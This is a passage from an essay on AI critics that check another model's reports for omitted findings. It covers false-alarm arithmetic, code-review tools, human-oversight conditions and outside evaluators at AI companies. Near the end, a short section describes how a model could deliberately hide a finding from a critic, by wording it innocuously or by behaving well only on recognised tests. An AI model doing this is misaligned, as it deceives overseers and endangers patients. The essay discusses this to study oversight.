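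These prices don't include the work of setting up the evolved prompt. The prompt flags any note that scores below 10, which works only if complete notes almost always score 10. But only 55.8% of commercial AI scribe notes that an earlier audit had cleared scored 10. A deployer therefore has to collect notes known to be complete and set a new threshold, and the clinicians' time this takes could easily cost more than the model calls.

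Model prices have fallen quickly in 2026, so the same calls would probably cost less now. A review can still be expensive if a product makes many more calls. Anthropic's Code Review, for example, uses a team of AI agents to look for bugs in a proposed code change. A typical review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*. The price is hundreds of times that of the evolved prompt, though a code change can be far larger than a clinical note.

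### How many flags are right

For most critics, the larger cost is the time people spend on false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of reports with a real omission, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a hospital runs a critic on 10,000 scans, and the narrow report leaves out a hazard in 1% of them. Suppose also that the critic detects every omission and has the false-alarm rate from Shin's control, 3 in 24 or 12.5%. It would raise 100 true flags and about 1,240 false ones (9,900 × 0.125), so only 7.5% of its flags would be right. If a radiologist needs two minutes to check each flag, the false ones would take about 41 hours. At five cents a scan, the model calls would cost $500, far less than the radiologist's time.

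The 7.5% is uncertain because the control had only 24 cases. Shin's data are compatible with a false-alarm rate as low as 3% or as high as 32%. A 3% rate would produce about 300 false flags and make 25% of all flags right, while a 32% rate would produce about 3,200 and make 3% right. For half the flags to be right, the rate would have to be about 1%, which is far too low for a control this small to establish.

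The kind of false alarm matters too. In one of the three in Shin's control, the reviewer disputed the category and follow-up that the report gave the nodule. In the other two, it flagged the report for not stating that something was absent or stable. A radiologist could dismiss those two quickly, and an instruction not to comment on the nodule might have prevented the first.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of showing a flag, which they used in designing OpenAI's code reviewer:

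P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × harm from a false alarm

When 7.5% of flags are correct, each takes two minutes to check and false alarms do no further harm, a flag is worth showing if a correct one is worth more than 2 / 0.075 ≈ 27 minutes of a radiologist's time. Catching a missed collapsed lung is easily worth that much, but adding a missing remark about an old scar is not.

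The harm from false alarms is the hardest to estimate. A false alarm can waste the time of the person who checks it and also mislead them. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest radiographs performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. False alarms can also make people less attentive to the next flag.

### Clinical notes, where omissions are common

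The ratio of true to false alarms is better when omissions are common. The next table takes 1,000 notes, 200 of which have an omission, and applies the detection and false-alarm rates that Fox and colleagues measured. The longer prompt with worked examples produces a score and a list of critical omissions, and the first row uses only the list.

| Method | Model cost | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Omissions not flagged |
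|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List from the longer prompt | $5 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 181 |
| Pipeline | $450 | 49 | 22 | 70% | 151 |
| Evolved prompt | $46 | 74 | 50 | 60% | 126 |

The evolved prompt finds the most omissions and costs a tenth as much to run as the pipeline, but its flags take longer to check, which can cancel out the savings. After a score of 9, the clinician has to reread the whole note against the transcript, while a flag from the pipeline might name the omission, such as a clindamycin allergy. Suppose that rereading takes five minutes and looking up a named fact takes one. Checking the evolved prompt's 124 flags then takes more than ten hours, and checking the pipeline's 71 takes a little over one. At $100 an hour, the total cost including the model calls is about $1,080 for the evolved prompt and $570 for the pipeline, or roughly $15 and $12 per omission found.

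It is hard to adjust either method to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. When the pipeline also flagged missing facts of middling importance, its detection rate rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but it wrongly flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. Lowering the evolved prompt's threshold by one point cut false alarms to 0.9% but also cut detection to 14.3%.

Both methods also raised false alarms much more often on notes from commercial scribes. With unchanged settings, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those the audit had cleared. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. In a batch with the same 200 omissions, only 37% of the pipeline's flags and 32% of the evolved prompt's would be right. Resetting the evolved prompt's threshold lowered its detection rate to 32.2% and its false alarm rate to 5.2%, so about 61% of its flags would be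 right.

Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions. The audit found something to report in 27.8% to 96.5% of commercial notes, depending on how strict it was, so a "cleared" note may still be incomplete.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Researchers have most closely studied the trade-off between finding more errors and inventing more errors in AI critics of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT wrote. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one so that raters could check whether a critique mentioned it. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked for ones that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

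Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the same code without AI help and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library the code used.

The models also reported many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the real bug, but also to contain a false claim. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and giving more or less weight to length when choosing one, but they did not know which setting was best for the people using the critiques.

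Combining people and the model improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false claims. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer false claims than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Because the person mainly filters what the critic finds, a problem the critic misses is likely to go unreported.

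The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement describe an often-quoted figure differently. The abstract says that people preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. The announcement gives the same 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, which would make it a comparison between two models.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors reread "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The answers CriticGPT flagged therefore tended to be worse, but about three in four flags did not lead to a much lower rating. Seeing the critique may also have made the contractors harsher.

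### AI code reviewers in daily use

CriticGPT was a research model for short pieces of code, whereas Trębacz and colleagues built a reviewer for OpenAI's Codex coding system. They chose to let it miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They also found that GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it saw only the changed lines. When it could read the whole project and run the code, it raised fewer false alarms and caught more critical bugs. A medical critic might benefit in the same way from a patient's earlier scans, which would show whether a worrying finding was new.

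Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. OpenAI makes the tool and reported this figure itself, and its employees may be unusually willing to use it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) is an independent study of public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It had enough data to measure four AI review tools. Developers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of the tools' comments, compared with 60% of comments from people. Tools that commented on particular lines did better than those that commented on a whole file.

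Newer tools seem to do better, though on a different measure. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers. Developers had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But a developer can close a discussion without changing anything, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns against treating a closed discussion as a repaired problem. Comments left unresolved aren't necessarily bad, either. In a sample of 470 unresolved comments with replies, developers had accepted the suggestion in 114 cases, rejected it as wrong in 67 and explained that the code was intentional in 112.

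In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between noisy review comments and abandoned code changes. They examined 98 abandoned changes that only automated tools had reviewed. In 59 of them, at most 30% of the comments concerned an important problem, as judged mainly by keywords. They did not score the comments on accepted changes, so the noise may be unrelated to the abandonment.

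Asking a critic for more than a verdict can raise false alarms without improving detection. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that six AI reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the problem and supply a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs in both conditions. This creates a trade-off for anyone designing a critic, because a flag that names the problem is much easier to check. With the benchmark's original labels and scoring, the false-rejection rates were 41.9% and 60.7%, so a deployer who tests a critic on poorly checked examples may greatly overestimate its false alarms.

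### Using another model to remove false flags

A further model call can check each flag before a person sees it. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes this step in Anthropic's own product and reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher, since engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

The added cost can be small. *HalluJudge* (2026) tested a model that detects review comments with no basis in the code, using projects at the software company Atlassian. Each check cost an average of $0.009. The model scored 0.85 on F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly flagged comments, and its judgments matched developers' preferences 67% of the time. At that price, checking all 1,340 flags from the 10,000 scans would cost about $12.

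Plausible mistakes are harder to remove. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise review comments that sound right but are technically wrong. About 64% of its comments were sound, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 accepted about 95%. Even if every comment they rejected was wrong, they removed no more than one in seven of the bad ones. Removing one in seven of the false flags in the scan example would cut them from 1,240 to about 1,060 and raise the share of all flags that are right from 7.5% to 8.6%.

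### How much attention people have left

Alert fatigue is the tendency to take warnings less seriously when most of them turn out not to matter. Hospitals see it with prescribing software, where doctors dismiss most drug-safety warnings. Shin did not measure alert fatigue but says deployers should plan for it. The clinical-note benchmark did not test how clinicians respond to flags over time.

Its effect on the scan example could be large. If radiologists check only half the flags, a critic that detects every hazard leads them to 50 of the 100. A critic that detects only half the hazards, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would also lead them to 50 if they checked every flag. With about 150 flags to read instead of 1,340, they would be more likely to keep checking them.

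Some evidence from software teams suggests that reviewers with more work than they can handle approve more of it without comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed changes tripled, and each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work therefore received no written feedback, although reviewers may have read some of it carefully.

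Cynthia and colleagues also found that developers replied to only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved AI comments, or about 7%. Some of the unanswered comments may have led to changes that nobody recorded.

Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily make it easier for people to keep up with reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Overloaded developers may be more likely to adopt AI review, so this result does not rule out a benefit. Developers found moving work to an earlier stage among the most helpful strategies, and the researchers recommend that developers deal with an AI reviewer's comments on their code before asking a colleague to look at it. A hospital could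 similarly have a program resolve the critic's simpler complaints before the report reaches a radiologist, provided that urgent findings still go straight to the radiologist.

### Cheaper designs

The simplest alternative is to replace the narrow instruction with an open one on every case. In Shin's short texts, the open instruction found nearly every emergency without a second call. But the open reports were about nine times as long as the answer to a single narrow question, so clinicians would have much more to read, whereas a critic adds text only when it raises a flag. Shin did not measure false alarms under the open instruction on texts. On images, some models reported objects that were not there.

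A field for "other critical findings" would keep the report short, adding only a few words of output. Nobody appears to have tested one on the nodule scenarios, although similar fields helped models reject impossible engineering problems. The field could produce false alarms, because a model may fill it in even when there is nothing to report. The formula for the share of correct flags applies to the field as well as to a critic. A first test would be cheap, with one call for each of Shin's 24 hazardous texts and 24 harmless ones.

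For clinical notes, the cheapest option with measured results is the list of critical omissions from the longer prompt. It cost half a cent a note and caught 9.6% of omissions, with 0.9% false alarms. It would suit a clinic that wants a few reliable warnings and does not treat an unflagged note as complete.

Reviewing only the riskiest cases could save money and attention. McAleese and colleagues found that people caught more problems and saw fewer invented ones when they started with the answers whose critiques scored highest. This saves human time but not model calls, because the critic has to review every answer before anyone can rank the critiques. To save calls too, a deployer has to choose which cases to send to the critic. Anthropic lets customers run its code reviewer once per proposed change, after every update or only on request, and the reviewer examines larger changes in more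 depth.

Choosing which cases to review is harder for omissions than for code. A large code change is easy to spot, but a narrow report that leaves out a collapsed lung looks like any other nodule report. The selection would have to use something else, such as the patient's symptoms or whether the scan came from an emergency department. If such a rule selected 2,000 of the 10,000 scans, and these contained 80 of the 100 omitted hazards, the same critic would raise 240 false flags instead of 1,240, and 25% of its flags would be right instead of 7.5%. But it would never review the scans containing the other 20 hazards. Nobody appears to have measured how well a rule like this would work for omitted findings.

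## When outside review counts as oversight

An AI critic can be accurate and inexpensive to run and still make no difference to a patient, because it only produces text. For its review to count as oversight rather than just a second opinion, someone has to read it, know what to do about it and be able to do it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change what it does or its effects. The paper treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argues that an overseer needs four things to achieve it.

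- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. An overseer whose stop button is broken, or whose objections nobody considers, has only what the researchers call pseudo-options.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so uneventful that they cannot keep their mind on it.
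- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have the other three and use them to push down applicants of colour.

The first three conditions are also the researchers' conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. The researchers deliberately leave that open, so their account is more useful for finding what an arrangement lacks than for proving it adequate.

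An AI critic cannot be the overseer under this definition because it is not a person, but it can help the person who is. Sterz and colleagues' list of things that make oversight more effective includes tools that select which outputs a person should review.

| Condition | What a critic can contribute | What still needs a person or institution |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Holding back a report, if a program allows it | Granting that power, and treating the patient |
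| Epistemic access | Naming a finding that the report lacks | Judging what it means for this patient |
| Self-control | Reviewing every report without tiring | Time and attention to deal with the flags |
| Fitting intentions | Following an instruction to look for omissions | Writing the instruction, and wanting to act on the answer |

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, also requires human overseers for high-risk systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

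The article also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it counts as disproportionate under the law. A model could not be one of the two verifiers. For other high-risk systems, a provider might build in a critic as one of its oversight measures, but a person would still have to be able to oversee the system.

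These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI-enabled medical devices belong to the second group, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

Sterz and colleagues found that the article requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but never mentions the input. This gap matters for omissions because a clinician can interpret a nodule report correctly without knowing that the scan also shows a collapsed lung. A court could perhaps read a right to see the input into the duty to let overseers monitor the system for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but the text does not state that right explicitly.

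### Access to the source

Both the critic and the person who acts on its flags need access to the source. A system can easily appear to meet this condition when it doesn't. A chest CT consists of many cross-sectional images, and a hospital might save money by sending the critic only those around the nodule. Even a critic from a different company with an excellent open-ended instruction could then approve the report, because the collapsed lung appears only in images it never received.

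The person's access can fail separately. If a clinician receives the message "possible pneumothorax" but cannot open the scan, they cannot assess the critic's judgement and can only trust it and pass it on, or ignore it.

### Power to change the outcome

A deployer also has to decide what a critic may do when it disagrees with the first model. Ali (2026) tested this choice in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* by keeping the reviews fixed and changing only the power attached to them.

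In the main task, a model chose one of seven policies on behalf of seven fictional parties. Its first duty was to keep one protected party within a set distance of its preferred policy. Among the policies that did this, it had to choose the one that was best for all seven parties together. A second call to the same model then reviewed the choice. Ali compared three rules:

- With no review, the original choice stood.
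- Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the choice whenever a program could read it.
- Under the evidence rule, a replacement took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the choice broke the first duty and that the replacement did not. A program checked the evidence.

Both models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, are fairly small and open. Few of their own choices on 96 tasks were exactly right under any rule.

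| Model | Right with no review | Right under broad override | Right under the evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 96 | 3 of 96 | 9 of 96 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 4 of 96 |

Broad override made Qwen's results worse. The reviewer corrected two wrong choices but changed seven of the eight right ones to wrong ones. Mistral's reviewer corrected six wrong choices and changed all four right ones to wrong ones, a small net gain. Under the evidence rule, the reviewer didn't change any right choices to wrong ones with either model, but it corrected only one wrong choice for Qwen and none for Mistral.

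A separate experiment, in which Ali supplied the choices, had more cases of each kind. With each model, broad override replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. The evidence rule necessarily left all 96 unchanged, because a correct choice breaks no duty. The rule also prevented the reviewer from improving choices that met the first duty but were not the best available. This made little difference on this task, because broad override turned only two of 96 such choices into the best one with Qwen and six with Mistral.

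It cost far more on a second task, which involved choosing public projects within a budget. There broad override corrected 49 of 96 improvable choices with Qwen and 84 with Mistral, while spoiling 57 and 39 of the 96 correct ones. Neither rule is therefore always better. If no choice breaks the first duty, the evidence rule gives more right answers when the share of choices that were correct to begin with is above

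r / (r + s)

where r is the share of improvable choices that broad override corrects and s is the share of correct choices that it spoils. On the budget task the threshold is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.59), or about 46%, for Qwen and 68% for Mistral. On the policy task it is 2% and 7%. A deployer therefore needs to know how often the first model is right before deciding how much power to give the second.

Letting the reviewer decline to intervene did not solve the problem. In a further test, Ali let the reviewer retain, replace or escalate each choice. Qwen retained all 48 correct choices, but also all 48 improvable ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the first duty. Mistral replaced every correct choice with a worse one. Neither model escalated any cases, so a deployer should not count on "escalate if you are unsure" as a safeguard without testing it.

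These were small models choosing from tables, whereas a critic looking for omissions needs to be able to add to a report but seldom to replace it. Shin's critic, for example, could add a warning but could not change the nodule work-up, so a bad addition would cause a false alarm but leave a correct work-up intact.

An evidence rule could limit those too. If the source is written, a program could require the critic to quote the passage that describes the missing finding, then check that the passage exists. This would catch invented findings but not exaggerated ones, since the program cannot judge whether the passage matters. Ali also warns that the rule's usefulness depends on how it defines valid evidence. If it accepted only findings from a fixed list of emergencies, the critic's task would become narrow again.

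A critic can also have too little power. If its flags go into a log that nobody reads until the patient has gone home, the hospital has the kind of pseudo-option that Sterz and colleagues describe.

### Different errors, measured where the critic works

A critic that repeats the task model's mistakes adds little. In Ali's experiment, for example, both models tended to misread the policy task in the same way, choosing the policy that suited the protected party best when they only had to keep that party within the limit. This error accounted for 68 of Qwen's 74 improvable choices and 88 of Mistral's 89. Review by the same model corrected only two of Qwen's 88 wrong choices and six of Mistral's 92.

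A shared misreading is the obvious explanation, but the reviewers may instead have been bad at finding the best policy, since they did about as poorly on the improvable choices that Ali supplied. A deployer could tell these explanations apart by having another model review the same choices. Either way, a user who knew that a second call had reviewed the choice would have learned almost nothing about whether it was right. The error correlation for the particular pair of models is much more informative.

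A critic's error rates also have to be measured in the setting where it will be used. The evolved prompt, for example, raised far more false alarms on notes from commercial scribes than on the benchmark. In Ali's study, Qwen's reviewer corrected 2% of improvable choices on one task and 51% on the other. A hospital that relied on a vendor's figures from another kind of document could misjudge the critic's error rates by a similar margin.

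Measured rates can also go out of date. Ali notes that even at temperature 0, a model may give different outputs after the model or the software that runs it changes. A hospital using a commercial model would need to know when the vendor changes it, and then repeat its tests.

### Findings specific enough to check

Epistemic access includes knowing what to do, so a flag has to identify the missing finding. A completeness score alone doesn't meet this condition, even if it is accurate.

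Sterz and colleagues warn that a system's output can anchor an overseer, who then pays more attention to evidence that agrees with it. One remedy is to show the output only after the person has formed their own view. A radiologist could read the scan first, then see the nodule report and the critic's list. This would protect the radiologist's independence but lose most of the time the narrow report was supposed to save, so hospitals might reasonably reserve this approach for a sample of cases.

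An overseer who has only a few seconds to respond may not have time to understand even a well-written flag. If the chance to override an output passes too quickly, they also lose causal power.

### When people leave out what the AI found

A specific and correct finding can still go unused. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how 101 US physicians use AI advice. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases from the researchers' NOHARM benchmark. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat assistant running GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. An automatic grader scored the 606 plans against specialists' ratings.

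The physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but even those who used it scored below leading models working alone. The chat transcripts show that GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan, which helps explain the lower scores. If the physicians had added everything the model suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own advice, because each included things the other had missed.

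In the 222 cases where physicians used the assistant, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages. Those who sent more did not write better plans.

Some of the omissions may not have been mistakes. A physician can have good reasons for rejecting advice, and the grader often counted an action as omitted when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have considered part of the answer. The cases were mostly low-acuity outpatient problems, and a physician would probably take a warning about a collapsed lung more seriously than a suggestion about follow-up.

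Physicians could consult the assistant for advice, but it did not flag gaps in a finished report as a critic does. Even so, the trial shows a weakness in Shin's scoring, which counted a finding as reported once the critic flagged it. By that standard, every appropriate suggestion the physicians ignored would also count as a success. If a critic catches 75% of omissions and clinicians act on 60% of its correct flags, they act on only 45% of the omissions. A hospital that evaluates a critic should therefore measure what clinicians did as well as what the critic found.

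### Someone answerable

A hospital also needs someone responsible for acting on flags and someone responsible for auditing the critic. Otherwise each party may assume another is doing it. Suppose a radiologist relies on the vendor to track how many omissions the critic misses, while the vendor relies on the radiologist to read every scan in full. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but only if each has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Here the radiologist doesn't know the critic's miss rate and the vendor can't intervene in a patient's care, so neither meets all three conditions.

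Naming a responsible person is not enough if that person has no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. A clinician who must sign a report but cannot add a finding to its fixed fields is in a similar position.

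Accountability can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must justify their conduct may pay closer attention, but may stop overriding a system if each override requires a written report. Similarly, clinicians may accept a critic's false alarms to save time if dismissing a flag takes a paragraph of explanation and accepting it takes one click. They may also dismiss correct flags if accepting one means reopening a signed report.

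Conflicting duties are another problem. A manager whose bonus depends on how quickly reports go out has a reason to set the critic's threshold too high. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that motivating, satisfying work could encourage better intentions. In the manager's case, having someone else set the threshold is a more direct fix.

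### Who checks the critic?

Shin writes that oversight "could be supplied externally". The 24-case test supports part of this claim by showing that a separate process can return information the narrow report left out, which improves epistemic access. It does not test whether anyone would understand the warning, have the power to respond or choose to do so. Shin does say that deployers have to implement and budget for the monitoring as an explicit process, so the disagreement is partly about how much "oversight" covers.

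A sceptic could object that the critic is also a fallible model. If the task model needs a critic because it makes mistakes, the critic needs one too, and so does every further critic.

The best reply to this regress is that a fallible check can be useful if its users know how often it fails. Doctors rely on studies of how often a blood test misses a disease or finds one that isn't there, rather than ordering a second test to verify every result. A critic with known detection and false-alarm rates could work the same way, and the regress would stop at the study that measured those rates.

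Wu and colleagues' test of their automatic grader is an example of such a study. One model matched the actions in each plan to the specialists' list, and a second model corrected the first one's mistakes. The researchers then compared the grader's output with 1,410 judgements by three physicians, rather than adding a third model to check the second. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the grader and the physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians. People are fallible too, but this result gives users a reason to trust the grader about as much as they would trust another physician.

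Measuring a critic's miss rate is harder, because the misses are among the reports it did not flag. Suppose the critic in the earlier example, with 10,000 scans, 100 omitted hazards and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, catches 90 of the hazards. The other ten are among about 8,670 unflagged reports. If radiologists reread 500 of those at random, they would have a 55% chance of finding no omissions, in which case they could not tell this critic from one that missed nothing.

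Planting known omissions is a better way to measure the critic's detection rate. If a hospital removes hazards from 100 complete reports and the critic flags 90 of them, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 82% to 95%. But planted omissions may be easier to catch than real ones, so a hospital would do best to also use omissions that come to light later, for example when a patient returns with a condition that was visible on the first scan.

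Shin proposes a further audit called reporting-complete evaluation. A certifier would require a system to report, while doing its narrow task, at least a fixed share of the hazards it reports under an open instruction. Like Shin's measure of the gap, this audit would not reveal hazards the model misses under both instructions, so the certifier would also need an independent list of what the inputs contain.

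If a critic's error rates are known, a hospital can decide whether to use it without needing an endless chain of reviewers to check it. Those rates are less useful for an individual patient. When a critic that catches 90% of omissions flags nothing, the report is more likely to be complete, but something may still be missing, as the argument about certification showed.

### Models that hide things on purpose

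The evidence so far concerns models that leave things out with no apparent aim. Shin describes this inattentional gap as the non-strategic counterpart of deception, in which a model misreports to reach a goal. A critic that is good at catching such omissions may fail to catch deception.

A model trying to conceal a finding could mention it in harmless-sounding terms, so that the critic would see it in the report and not flag it. It could also recognise planted tests and behave well on them, so that the measured error rates would not reflect its behaviour in real use. This second possibility has some support. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

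None of the experiments on omitted findings tested a critic against a model trying to evade it. A deployer worried about concealment would need tests in which the task model has a reason to hide something.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun to study concealment by models, among other subjects, from inside AI companies. Their arrangements are a useful contrast with an AI critic because they involve people with negotiated rights.

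On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI models, now had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

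An earlier METR review shows what a reviewer can find with access to the source. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, so nobody could have found the problem by checking that sentence alone. Brinsa complains that redactions then kept most of the evidence for METR's conclusions from the public.

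OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

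Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

An evaluator with a limited scope is in much the same position as a task model with a narrow instruction, because readers may take its silence about everything else as reassurance. Apollo Research negotiated a partial remedy, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers can at least learn what the evaluators could not examine. In the AbsenceBench experiments, models found deletions much more easily when a marker replaced the missing text. Openly declaring a limit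 or redaction may help human readers in a similar way.

Access and publication still do not give evaluators control over what a company does. A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the evaluators have considerable epistemic access, but their causal power depends mostly on how others react to what they publish. By contrast, a program can let a hospital's critic hold back every report it flags, but the critic has no right to tell anyone if the hospital switches it off.
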